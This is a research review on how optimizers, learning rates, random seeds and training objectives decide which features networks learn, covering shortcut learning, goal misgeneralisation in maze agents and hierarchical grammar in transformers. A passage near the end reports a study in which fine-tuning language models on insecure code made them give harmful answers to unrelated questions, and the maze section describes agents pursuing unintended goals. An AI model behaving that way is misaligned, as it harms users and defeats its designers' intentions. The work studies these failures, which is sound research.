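Vasudeva and colleagues had reached a less favourable view of SGD a year earlier. They put a coloured 2×2-pixel patch in the corner of MNIST images. One class contained zeros with a red patch, and the other contained ones and twos with a green patch. They trained a network with one hidden layer, then swapped the colours in the test images so that the patch and the digit matched different classes.

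| Optimizer | Accuracy with swapped colours | Agreement with a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 66.6% | 95.5% |
| Adam | 86% | 84% |

The network trained with Adam relied much less on the patch. The second column measures simplicity by comparing each network's answers with those of a linear model trained on the same task. By this measure, the SGD network had an almost linear decision boundary, and the Adam network had a more complex one.

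A network with an almost linear boundary could still use the digit. With two classes, whenever two classifiers disagree, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies cannot differ by more than their rate of disagreement. Given the figures in the table, the linear model's accuracy must therefore be about 70 per cent, slightly above the SGD network's. A linear model can evidently learn a good deal about whether a digit is a zero. When the Adam network disagreed with the linear model, the Adam network must nearly always have been right.

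The accompanying theory uses points in a plane. One class forms a single cluster on the left, and the other forms two on the right, one above and one below the middle. A vertical line separates most of the points, but the best boundary bends. Vasudeva and colleagues proved, for unlimited data and a simplified loss, that gradient descent turns every hidden unit towards the horizontal axis, which gives a straight boundary. Sign descent moves the weights for both coordinates equally far at each step. Half of the units then point diagonally, and the boundary bends. In a run with 5,000 points and the ordinary loss, Adam's bent boundary improved test accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points.

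The advantage was larger on the collages of digits and photographs. In this version, the photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched it 95 per cent of the time. On the worst-performing of the four combinations of digit and photograph, the SGD network was right 0.81 per cent of the time and the Adam network 14.17 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent, so the Adam network still relied on the digit, though less than the SGD network did. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised these figures to 71.04 per cent for SGD and 84.66 per cent for Adam, so the Adam network had also learned more about the photographs than its original answers showed.

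Results were similar on a data set of 50-bit strings. One bit usually matched the label, and a more complex rule over eight other bits always did. Test accuracy was 89.58 per cent with SGD and 97.87 per cent with Adam.

### Strength against linearity

The two studies seem to disagree about whether a simplicity bias protects a network from shortcuts, but differences in the strength of the shortcut could explain this. If the coloured patch was a stronger feature than the digit, SGD would have learned the patch first and relied on it, as it did with the bright pixel. The same bias would have favoured the digit over the single pixel if the pixel was the weaker feature.

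A rough calculation makes this plausible. Suppose intensities run from 0 to 1 and the classes are equally common. Each pixel location is bright in a tenth of the images, which gives the pixel feature a variance of 0.1 along any direction that separates the classes. The patch has a variance of 2, because its four red and four green values all change together between the classes. The patch's variance is therefore about twenty times the pixel's. But the digits also matter, and telling a zero from a one is easier than telling ten digits apart. Vasudeva and colleagues did not vary the brightness of their patch, which would have been the direct test.

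The studies also define "simple" differently. Dragutinović and colleagues call a solution simple if it uses only the strongest components, while Vasudeva and colleagues call it simple if its boundary is nearly linear. The coloured patch is simple in both senses, so the experiment that uses it can't distinguish between the definitions. The dim pixel makes it possible to distinguish them, because it is easy to classify with a linear boundary but its signal is weak. SGD's preference for the digit over the dim pixel fits the first definition and contradicts the second.

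Feature strength does not explain every case either. In Yunis's collages of digits and vehicles, switching to Muon did not make the networks use the vehicle photograph, although one might expect an optimizer that learns all features together to give the photograph more influence.

### Noise from small batches

The analysis of simplified Muon assumes that every step uses all the training data. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) showed that small batches can bring back the sequential learning that Muon otherwise lacks.

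Suppose the gradient is 4 for one component and 1 for another. With exact gradients, Muon moves both by the same amount because it keeps only the direction. A small batch adds random error to each gradient. If that error has a standard deviation of 10, the sign is right about 66 per cent of the time for the first component and 54 per cent for the second. Wrong steps cancel some of the right ones, so the average movement is 0.31 of a full step for the first and 0.08 for the second. The first component therefore moves almost four times as fast as the second, much as it would under SGD.

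For the two-layer linear network, Jacobs and Burkholz derived the average path under heavy noise:

dc/dt = √c·(s − c)

A component of strength s that starts near zero now takes time proportional to 1/√s to learn. A component of strength 4 takes half as long as one of strength 1, so the stronger component is again learned first, but with a smaller lead than under gradient descent. Adding layers widens the lead. The derivation assumes that noise is equally large in all directions and shrinks as the loss falls, but Jacobs and Burkholz say that noise from real batches is more structured.

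They also trained a 20-layer linear network on data explained by only five features. Sign descent on the full data set fitted the training examples but spread the solution over many features and missed the true one. Using small batches recovered the five features, as did adding random noise to the full gradient.

Any prediction about Muon must therefore account for batch size, but nobody yet knows how small a batch must be to make a difference. Dragutinović and colleagues' Muon network came to rely on the pixel with batches of only 64 images. The threshold depends on how large the noise is relative to the gradient, which neither group reported for that network.

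### Large learning rates

Changing the learning rate can also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut, even with the same optimizer. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained networks with a range of learning rates, up to the point where training broke down. On coloured digits, pairs of digits, collages and several other data sets, higher learning rates generally made the networks rely less on the shortcut. The pattern held for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and with Adam as well as SGD.

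They attribute the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network follows the shortcut and gets the examples that conflict with it wrong. A large learning rate makes the weights and outputs grow quickly, so the network becomes confident in those wrong answers, which cross-entropy penalises heavily.

Suppose a dataset has two classes and 2.5 per cent of its examples conflict with the shortcut, the same proportion as in Barsbey and colleagues' coloured digits. If the network's output favours the shortcut's label by a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 on an ordinary example and 1.31 on a conflicting one, and the conflicting examples contribute about 10 per cent of the total loss. With a margin of 5, the losses are 0.007 and 5.007, and the conflicting examples contribute 95 per cent, so training concentrates on the cases where the shortcut fails. With a small learning rate, according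 to Barsbey and colleagues, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

Networks were more accurate on balanced test data when conflicting examples had at some point taken up a larger share of the loss, which supports this account. Barsbey and colleagues say the account is far from a complete explanation. It also applies only when the training data contain conflicting examples. In the digit-and-pixel data, both features always agreed during training, so networks could not make mistakes on conflicting examples, and the account gives no reason to expect a larger learning rate to help.

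A simplicity ranking does not account for learning rate or batch size. On small photographs, Barsbey and colleagues found that networks trained at high learning rates attended more to outlines and less to backgrounds and surface texture than networks trained at low rates. Hermann and colleagues likewise found that higher learning rates raised shape bias in ImageNet networks.

### When simpler mappings took longer to learn

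The studies so far assume that networks learn simpler functions sooner, at least with SGD. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) tested this assumption directly and found a combination of optimizer and architecture with which networks learned simpler functions later.

The task had four objects: a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle. Each object received one of four two-bit labels, which gives 256 possible assignments, and Ren trained a separate network on each assignment. In the orderly assignments, one bit stands for colour and the other for shape. In others, the labels are shuffled so that neither bit has a consistent meaning. In the simplest, all four objects share one label.

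Ren measured the simplicity of an assignment by the number of bits needed to write down its rules, and learning time by the area under the training curve. A positive correlation between the two means that networks learned simpler assignments faster. The table gives the correlations for networks trained with cross-entropy.

| Input and network | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Short vectors, fully connected | 0.65 | 0.66 |
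| Longer vectors, fully connected | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Images, fully connected | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Images, ResNet | 0.67 | −0.51 |

Only the ResNet trained with Adam learned the more complex assignments faster. Neither the images nor the architecture alone can explain this, because the fully connected network learned simpler assignments faster on the same images, and so did the ResNet when trained with SGD. With squared error, the ResNet showed no detectable link between complexity and learning speed under SGD, and a weaker reversal under Adam (−0.29).

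The reversal also depends on the measure of simplicity. Ren's second measure was how consistently similar objects received similar labels. By that measure, the ResNet trained with Adam showed no detectable link in either direction.

Ren left the explanation to future work. Each data set had only four examples, and all 256 networks in a group started from the same weights, so another random seed might give a different correlation. The result undermines the assumption that simpler always means faster. But no training run had two competing features, so the result does not show which of the two a ResNet trained with Adam would use.

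### Evidence from larger networks

Dragutinović and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, and each took minutes. They also tested a small transformer on sequences that step through the numbers 1 to 8 in a circle. The training data included forward steps of 1, 2 and 3 and backward steps of 1 and 3. The model also learned to continue sequences with backward steps of 2, which were not in the training data, when trained with SGD but not with Muon.

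A proposed explanation concerns attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer's attention layer. In a simplified model, gradient descent provably learns one head at a time, while a simplified version of Muon learns all of them together. With Muon, different heads may therefore store related steps separately, without a shared rule.

SGD's advantage on this task disappeared when the researchers made any of three changes that language models normally include: switching to cross-entropy, adding layer normalisation, or adding the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers contain.

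Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on Waterbirds, celebrity faces, and two text data sets, one of sentence pairs and one of online comments. Adam gave better accuracy on the worst-performing group in all four. Barsbey and colleagues found that higher learning rates helped a pretrained Swin Transformer, a vision model, on faces and birds. They also trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, where the choice of learning rate changed test accuracy by no more than a couple of percentage points. ImageNet's standard labels do not mark shortcuts, and the evidence about shortcuts in that experiment comes mainly from maps of which pixels influenced the model's answers.

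The largest experiments with Muon measured the network's complexity, not its use of shortcuts. Jacobs and Burkholz trained a vision transformer on ImageNet and a language model with 162 million parameters on web text. They calculated each network's effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it makes substantial use of. Smaller batches gave a lower effective rank in both, as their theory predicts. In the vision model's attention layers, one measure of effective rank rose by about 42 per cent from the smallest batches to the largest. In the language model, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6 per cent, or 0.3 per cent when they scaled the learning rate with it.

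The comparison between SGD and Muon is also partly hypothetical for large language models. Dragutinović and colleagues note that SGD is too unstable at that scale for anyone to have used it successfully yet, so the realistic alternatives to Muon are Adam and its variants. On the number sequences, Adam and its common variant AdamW also failed on the unseen step.

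## Colour or shape in maze-running agents

Two networks can learn different features even when their architecture, training task and optimizer are the same. A well-documented case comes from reinforcement learning, in which a network, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on simple video games, then changed the games to find out which goals the agents had learned.

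In one game, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The maze and the line's position changed each round, so the agent could not memorise a route. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to reach it.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent still navigates competently but may pursue a goal the designer did not intend. In training, colour and shape both identified the goal perfectly, so the reward did not indicate whether the designer wanted lines or yellow things.

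The agents' preference for colour seemed to support the simplicity explanation, because a single pixel is enough to detect a colour, while recognising a diagonal line requires comparing several. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn goals based on simpler features, and Scimeca and colleagues found a similar preference for colour in image classifiers. The agents' behaviour was also consistent across several random seeds.

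### A hundred agents in a simpler maze

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) re-examined the experiment and found a flaw in the images. The game shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 mazes, the line disappeared completely in about half and the gem in about a fifth.

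Missing lines alone probably do not explain the result. If the two objects disappeared independently and an agent with no preference headed for whatever it could detect, it would reach the gem first in about 65 per cent of the mazes, well below 89 per cent.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a simpler game. Every maze was five squares by five and had no dead ends, so the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the line and the gem in exactly matching colours. Training an agent now took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train agents in groups of 100. Agents in a group differed only in the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the mazes it trained on.

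The researchers tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes and measured its preference as the share of mazes in which it reached a given object first. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. When they paired a yellow line with an invisible object, an agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference. They also recorded how many steps each agent took, since a trained agent needs about four and a randomly moving one about 96.

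Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents preferred it to the gem, while others still preferred the gem. When the line was blue, some agents took much longer to reach either object.

### Red, green and blue channels

A preference for yellow cannot explain why a green line would attract an agent but a red one would not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. Each pixel has three numbers between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green.

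| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training goal) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue line | 0 | 0 | 255 |

Suppose an agent has learned to find the yellow line through the green channel alone. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it goes to the gem, because the red line has a green value of 0. If the line is green instead, it has the same green value as the gem, but the agent goes to the line because it is identical to the training goal in the green channel, while the gem has an unfamiliar shape.

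An agent that uses the red channel makes the opposite choices. The green line has a red value of 0, so the agent goes to the gem. A red line matches the training goal exactly in the red channel, so the agent goes to the line. Someone who ran only the original test would conclude that this agent had learned shape and the first agent had learned colour, although they differ only in the channel they use.

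By this account, the red line should have attracted the agents that used the red channel, yet few of the first 100 agents chose it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the textured backgrounds were responsible, because their colours are unevenly spread across the three channels, which can make a line easier to detect in one channel than in another. They trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, where an object with a value of 0 in a channel is invisible in that channel. The results for red and green lines were then much more similar. The agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they had learned to use both channels.

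The explanation also predicts that agents that prefer the green line to the red line should prefer the yellow gem to the red line too, because the red line is missing from the green channel in both tests. A linear regression across the 100 agents supported this. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in its choice between the gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

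With 1,000 mazes per test, each preference has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so measurement error cannot account for much of the remaining 44 per cent. Some agents had apparently learned more than a colour channel. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it had learned both shape and colour, and gave more weight to shape.

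Another group of 100 agents fits the explanation less well. These agents trained on a red line against a black background, so the goal appeared only in the red channel. The researchers expected them all to behave alike, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, about half chose each. In the red channel, the yellow line is identical to the training goal, so the agents that chose the gem must have responded to something else. They may have avoided the yellow line because of its green component, which the training goal lacked. Ramanauskas and Şimşek do not explain this result.

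### Rare agents

A white line is visible in all three colour channels, which gives an agent more ways to detect it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents on a white line, again changing only the random seed, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Two agents were indifferent between a white line and a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue. Only one of the 512 agents both moved competently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

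The researchers searched thousands of measurements for oddities, so they were bound to find some. They dismiss one, an agent whose preferences among three colours formed a cycle, because each preference was close to an even split. But a strong preference measured over 1,000 mazes is not a sampling accident. A designer who trained ten agents would have about a 2 per cent chance of including a type that occurs once in 512.

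### Ties between equally simple cues

The prediction from simplicity was roughly right for the yellow line, since colour explained much of what the agents did. Detecting yellow requires high red, high green and low blue values, but detecting the goal on a black background requires only one high value. A designer who applied the theory strictly would therefore have expected agents to learn to detect high red or high green rather than yellow.

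The simplicity theory does not predict which colour channel an agent will follow. "High red value" and "high green value" are equally simple rules, because they differ only in the channel they use, yet the choice between them determined whether an agent went to the gem or to the line.

With black backgrounds, the random seed largely determined which feature an agent followed, just as it largely determined which of several equally complex slabs a network used in the work of Shah and colleagues. One outcome became much more common with textured backgrounds, and also when one of two coloured objects was larger. A designer could measure some of the factors that affect the outcome, such as how strongly the goal stands out from the background in each channel.

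Training agents with more seeds would not alone have revealed the tie in the original experiment, because most agents preferred the gem to the red line regardless of seed. Differences between agents appeared when the researchers changed the line to green. The designer also had to think of colour as three separate channels, which is not how people see it.

Contrary to prediction, some maze agents favour shape over colour. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, then let them choose between pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and showed little preference for diamonds.

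Brown and Young fitted a model to the choices of 298 agents and estimated how strongly each feature carried over to new objects. Crosses scored 8.9, rings and plus signs 6.1, blue 4.8, red 4.5, diamonds 3.5 and black 1.6. Black was the colour of the maze walls, which made it a poor cue for finding the goal. Blue and red scored higher than diamonds, so a designer would need to rank individual features rather than shape and colour as a whole.

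The reversal may have to do with image size. Each maze square measured 16 by 16 pixels in Brown and Young's images, while an object in the original experiment could shrink to between one and four coloured pixels, which leaves little shape to learn. The two experiments also used different networks, and Brown and Young trained each agent with only one seed. The large number of agents partly makes up for this, but the ranking could still differ for another architecture.

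### Underspecification

The maze agents are an example of underspecification, in which the training data and procedure allow several solutions that score equally in training and behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate it with a standard model of an epidemic. The model has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D that the person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate

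β − 1/D

A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. The two pairs fit the early case numbers equally well, but about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 4.5 per cent with the second. If a program fits the model to early data only, its forecast depends on arbitrary details such as the starting guess for D.

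D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. For instance, doctors often draw ink marks around skin lesions that they consider cancerous, so a network has to use the marks to get the best score. Networks trained in the same way should share this defect. With underspecification, the shortcut is no more accurate on the training data than the alternatives, so some networks may avoid it by luck.

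One test of how common underspecification is used 50 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different seeds. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's ordinary accuracy did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images, so a designer could not have used it to pick a robust network.

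In another experiment, researchers trained five copies of the language model BERT from different seeds, then separately trained each copy 20 more times to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All 100 resulting models were between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent accurate. The researchers then measured a specific shortcut, the models' tendency to link professions with men or women, and checked how closely it followed American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was hardly related to accuracy. Models that came from the same copy tended to be similar, so the seed of the first training stage still mattered after the second.

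### Seeds in larger and newer models

Later studies found the same pattern in other kinds of model. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recognition model with about two billion parameters using six seeds. Error rates differed by 0.04 percentage points on recordings like those in the training data and by 8.57 points on a different collection. The seed with the lowest error on the familiar recordings had the highest on the new ones. With a model four times as large and three seeds, error rates differed by 0.06 points on the familiar recordings and 2.66 points on the new ones.

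All these runs started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the data and dropout. The spread stayed large when the researchers turned dropout off. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that in small transformers, initial weights and data order affected behaviour outside the training distribution about equally, and neither affected accuracy within it.

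Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers, differing only in their seed, on statements about the relative positions of cities. Their final losses were within 5 per cent of one another. Yang and Park then taught each model a new geometric task using cities from the same part of the world, and tested the models on combinations of cities from the Americas and elsewhere. Accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Of the 27 models with the lowest loss after initial training, only two were among the 15 that generalised best.

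Yang and Park traced much of the difference to how the models represented the cities internally. In a separate version of the experiment, adding the cities' true coordinates to the models' internal activity raised accuracy from 17 to 90 per cent. A simple test of the models before the second stage picked out good ones better than the loss did, but it still missed more than half of them. Ten public versions of the 410-million-parameter language model Pythia also differed by seed. After training on separate facts about invented people and places, they answered between 30 and 54 per cent of questions that required combining two of the facts.

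There is less evidence from the largest models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) trained 12 open language models, with up to 671 billion parameters, to write insecure code. This training can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Two models showed this effect with both of the seeds tested, and three showed it with only one. Llama-3.1-70B's score on a ten-point scale of good behaviour fell by 0.99 with one seed and 2.06 with the other, and only the second drop was statistically significant. With two seeds per model, part of that difference could be measurement noise. Repeating the first stage of training with hundreds of seeds, as Yang and Park did, is too expensive for models of this size.

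## Word order or sentence structure in transformers

Random seeds can also affect which grammatical rule a transformer learns, even when one rule looks much simpler than the other. In the best-studied example, a network turns an English statement into a yes/no question. McCoy, Frank and Linzen generated 100,000 training examples from a small artificial grammar, and two rules fit all of them. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb (a helping verb such as "does") to the front. The hierarchical rule moves the main clause's auxiliary, wherever it appears.

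| Statement | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
|---|---|---|
| My walrus does move the dogs that do wait. | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? | Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait? |
| My walrus who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my walrus who sing does move? | Does my walrus who doesn't sing move? |

The rules give the same result for the first statement but different results for the second, where a clause comes between the subject and its verb. All the training questions are of the first kind, so the second kind serves as a conflict test. Half of the training examples only require the network to copy a statement. Some of these statements have a clause after the subject, so the network has seen such sentences, but never as questions.

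Researchers usually score only the first word of the question, which is enough to tell the rules apart. On the conflict test, the linear rule scores 0 per cent and the hierarchical rule 100 per cent. A random choice among the four auxiliaries (do, does, don't and doesn't) scores 25 per cent.

A program for the linear rule scans the sentence from the left and stops at the first auxiliary. A program for the hierarchical rule is longer because it must first identify which words belong to the subject. Comparing the rules by length therefore suggests that networks would learn the linear one. Children learn the hierarchical rule, although they rarely hear sentences that rule out the linear one. Noam Chomsky took this as evidence that people have an inborn bias towards sentence structure.

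### Early failure and late success

The first result for transformers was that they followed word order, as simplicity predicts. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small transformers with ten random seeds. The median accuracy on the conflict test was 0.03 per cent, with almost no variation between seeds. The best of the recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, reached a median of 32.9 per cent. Transformers also followed word order in three other tasks, on verb tense, negation and the meaning of words like "himself". Petty and Frank concluded that transformers do well on grammar tests because of their huge training sets, not because the architecture favours sentence structure.

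Two years later, transformers learned the hierarchical rule from the same kind of data. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) kept training for 300,000 steps, long after the networks had mastered ordinary test sentences. When accuracy on those sentences levelled off, the average on the conflict test was below 40 per cent. By the end it had risen to about 80 per cent, and several of the ten seeds came close to 100. Murty and colleagues blamed the earlier failures on stopping training too soon.

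These figures are for the best of five network depths. Most seeds succeeded at intermediate depths, while very shallow and very deep networks rarely or never did. Weight size, a common measure of simplicity, grew at every depth and did not distinguish the depths that worked from those that failed. A better indicator was how closely a network's internal computation resembled a tree that combines words into phrases.

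### The training objective

The two studies differed in training objective as well as training time. Petty and Frank used a sequence-to-sequence objective, in which one part of the network reads the statement and another learns to produce the question. Murty and colleagues used language modelling, in which the network learns to predict every word of the statement and the question from the words before it. For the first walrus sentence, language modelling trains the network on 21 predictions, counting punctuation and the marker that requests a question, while the sequence-to-sequence objective trains it on only the last ten.

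*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this difference mattered by comparing five objectives on five tasks. The other three objectives were choosing the right auxiliary from a list, filling in blanks, and prefix language modelling, which uses a single network but trains it only on the output. The tasks were forming English questions, forming German questions, forming passive sentences, changing past tense to present, and choosing a verb form that agrees with its subject.

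Only language modelling gave high accuracy on the conflict tests for all five tasks. On English questions it averaged about 75 per cent over five seeds, and some seeds reached 100. Networks trained just as long with the other objectives did much worse on these questions, so stopping too soon cannot fully explain the earlier failures. The objective also mattered for a recurrent network, which learned the hierarchical rule with language modelling but not with the sequence-to-sequence objective.

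Prefix language modelling and the sequence-to-sequence objective were partial exceptions. With 12 layers, prefix language modelling averaged 60 per cent on English questions, and three of its five seeds reached 100 per cent. Some versions of it matched full language modelling on German questions and passive sentences. The sequence-to-sequence objective scored well on tense, but possibly for the wrong reason, since a network could pass that test by making the verb agree with the first noun. A linear classifier identified each word's grammatical category with 99 per cent accuracy from the language model's internal activations, but with only 50 per cent accuracy from the sequence-to-sequence network's.

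First-word accuracy can also overstate what a network has learned. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) trained transformers of about 200,000 parameters as language models and scored both the first word and the whole question. A plain transformer began with the right verb more often than the wrong one, but its complete questions matched the linear rule more often than the hierarchical one. On a version of the tense task, all the transformers fit the linear rule better than the hierarchical one.

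DuSell and Cotterell then gave some transformers a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. Many parsing programs use stacks to keep track of unfinished phrases. With the best type of stack, an average of 32 per cent of complete questions followed the hierarchical rule, whereas earlier studies had typically found none. The training objective and data were the same, so the architecture must have made the difference.

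### Both rules in one network

A network that follows one rule may also contain the other. Ahuja and colleagues searched for smaller networks inside a language model by switching off some of its attention heads without changing any weights. The full model had trained for 15,000 steps and scored 30 per cent on the conflict test. One of the smaller networks scored 100 per cent on that test, and another scored 0 per cent while still answering ordinary test questions perfectly.

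The researchers could find the linear subnetwork after about 6,000 training steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the full model scored only 5 per cent. Both remained until the end of training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule. Finding the linear subnetwork earlier fits the idea that networks learn simpler rules first.

The search used 100 sentences from the conflict test, but this selection does not seem to have created the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither rule in networks with random weights or in trained networks with one attention head per layer, although the trained networks averaged about 70 per cent on the conflict test.

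Ambiguity in the training data seems to make the model retain both the linear and the hierarchical rule. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the model generalised perfectly after a few thousand steps. They then searched over 128 settings and found no subnetwork that followed the linear rule.

### The shortest grammar for whole sentences

Language models can come to prefer the hierarchical rule, which is surprising if the linear rule is simpler. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a comparison of simplicity has to cover everything the model must predict. A language model has to predict whole sentences, and a grammar built from phrases may describe those more briefly than one based on word order.

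They tested this on the agreement task because its grammars are easy to write. After "my zebra by the yaks", the hierarchical rule requires "swims", which agrees with "zebra", while the linear rule requires "swim", which agrees with the nearest noun, "yaks". Both rules gave the same verb forms in the training sentences.

The method comes from the cognitive scientist Amy Perfors and her colleagues, who had used it to study how children could learn grammar. It scores a grammar G on data D by its posterior probability, which in logarithms is

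log p(G | D) = log p(G) + log p(D | G) + constant

The first term, the prior, measures the grammar's simplicity and falls with each added rule or symbol for a type of phrase. The second term, the likelihood, measures fit, which is how probable the training sentences are under the grammar. The negative of the total is a description length, the number of bits needed to encode the grammar and then use it to encode the data.

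Ahuja and colleagues wrote a hierarchical grammar, a linear grammar and two extreme alternatives. One alternative lists every sentence type in the data, where a type is a sequence of categories such as determiner, singular noun, verb. The other, called a one-state grammar, lets any category follow any other. They scored all four grammars on a varied data set with 120 sentence types and a less varied one with 12. Scores closer to zero are better.

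| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Likelihood, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Prior, 12 types | Likelihood, 12 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| List of types | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | −172 |

The list gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, so its likelihood score is 120 × ln(1/120), or −574. No grammar here fits better, but the list is very long because it includes every type. The one-state grammar is very short but fits badly, because it gives most of its probability to sequences that never occur.

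On the varied data, the hierarchical grammar has the best total. It fits slightly worse than the linear grammar, so its whole advantage comes from being shorter. It needs 38 rules and takes about 1,451 bits to describe, while the linear grammar needs 63 rules and about 1,782 bits. A hierarchical grammar can define a noun phrase once and use it as both subject and object, but a left-to-right grammar has to repeat much of that definition for each position.

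A transformer trained on sentences of these 120 types chose the hierarchical verb form nearly 100 per cent of the time in the conflict test. It also did much better on the other verbs in each sentence than it would have by always making them agree with the first noun.

On the 12-type data, the one-state grammar had the best total, and transformers did not generalise hierarchically. They chose the hierarchical form about 50 per cent of the time, so they had no preference for either rule. Both training sets contained 50,000 sentences, so the likely cause is the difference in variety.

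### Whether the comparison rescues simplicity

The linear rule is shorter by itself, but on the varied data the hierarchical grammar is the shorter way to account for whole sentences. This resolves the apparent contradiction. A designer who compared only the rules would have guarded against the wrong solution.

The scores depend only on the training sentences and the candidate grammars, so anyone could have calculated them before training a network. But Ahuja and colleagues compared the grammars when they already knew that transformers could generalise hierarchically. They did not compare grammars for question formation, where a grammar would have to describe pairs of related sentences. Writing the candidates by hand was feasible with eight word categories, but would be much harder for ordinary text.

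The result also depends on how well each grammar is written. When an algorithm merged redundant parts, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the varied data shrank from 229 to 67. However, the hierarchical grammar still led after every change the researchers made to the prior's settings.

The theory matches the network less closely on the 12-type data. The hierarchical grammar still beats the linear one, so a designer who compared only those two would have made the wrong prediction. A network that had learned the one-state grammar would also have guessed the verb form in ordinary sentences. After merging, the best grammar generated both hierarchical and linear sentences, which fits the network's lack of preference better.

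Network depth also changed the outcome. On the 12-type data, two-layer transformers followed the linear rule almost every time, while those with more than four layers had no preference. The grammar scores were the same at every depth. DuSell and Cotterell point out that simplicity is always relative to how a learner represents its solutions.

The explanation fits the differences between objectives only roughly. A network that picks an auxiliary from a list has little need to model the rest of the sentence. But sequence-to-sequence networks usually failed even though they have to produce a whole question, perhaps because they can copy most of the words from the statement without learning how they fit together. Networks trained with prefix language modelling learn to predict the same output and sometimes succeeded, so the number of words a network must predict does not fully determine which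 rule it learns.

Simplicity can therefore still explain the results on the varied data, but two data sets are little evidence for a predictive theory. The comparison also yields only one rule for each data set, although networks trained on the same data can learn different rules.

### Centre-embedded clauses and random seeds

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis studied this variation in *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), using 50 seeds per condition. They suspected that the rule depends on centre-embedded clauses, which interrupt the main clause, as in "The keys that unlock the cabinet are here". Other clauses come at the end of the sentence and leave the main subject next to its verb.

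In question formation, centre-embedded clauses appear only in the statements that the network copies. Qin and colleagues therefore kept the questions the same and changed only the copying examples. Without centre-embedded statements, none of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule. Every network answered the ordinary test questions perfectly.

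The two rules for forming questions were equally simple in all these conditions, so ranking them by simplicity could not have predicted the change. Comparing whole grammars might have, because centre-embedded statements make it more useful for a network to model phrases. Designers can also use such statements to influence which rule a network learns, without adding any questions that distinguish the two.

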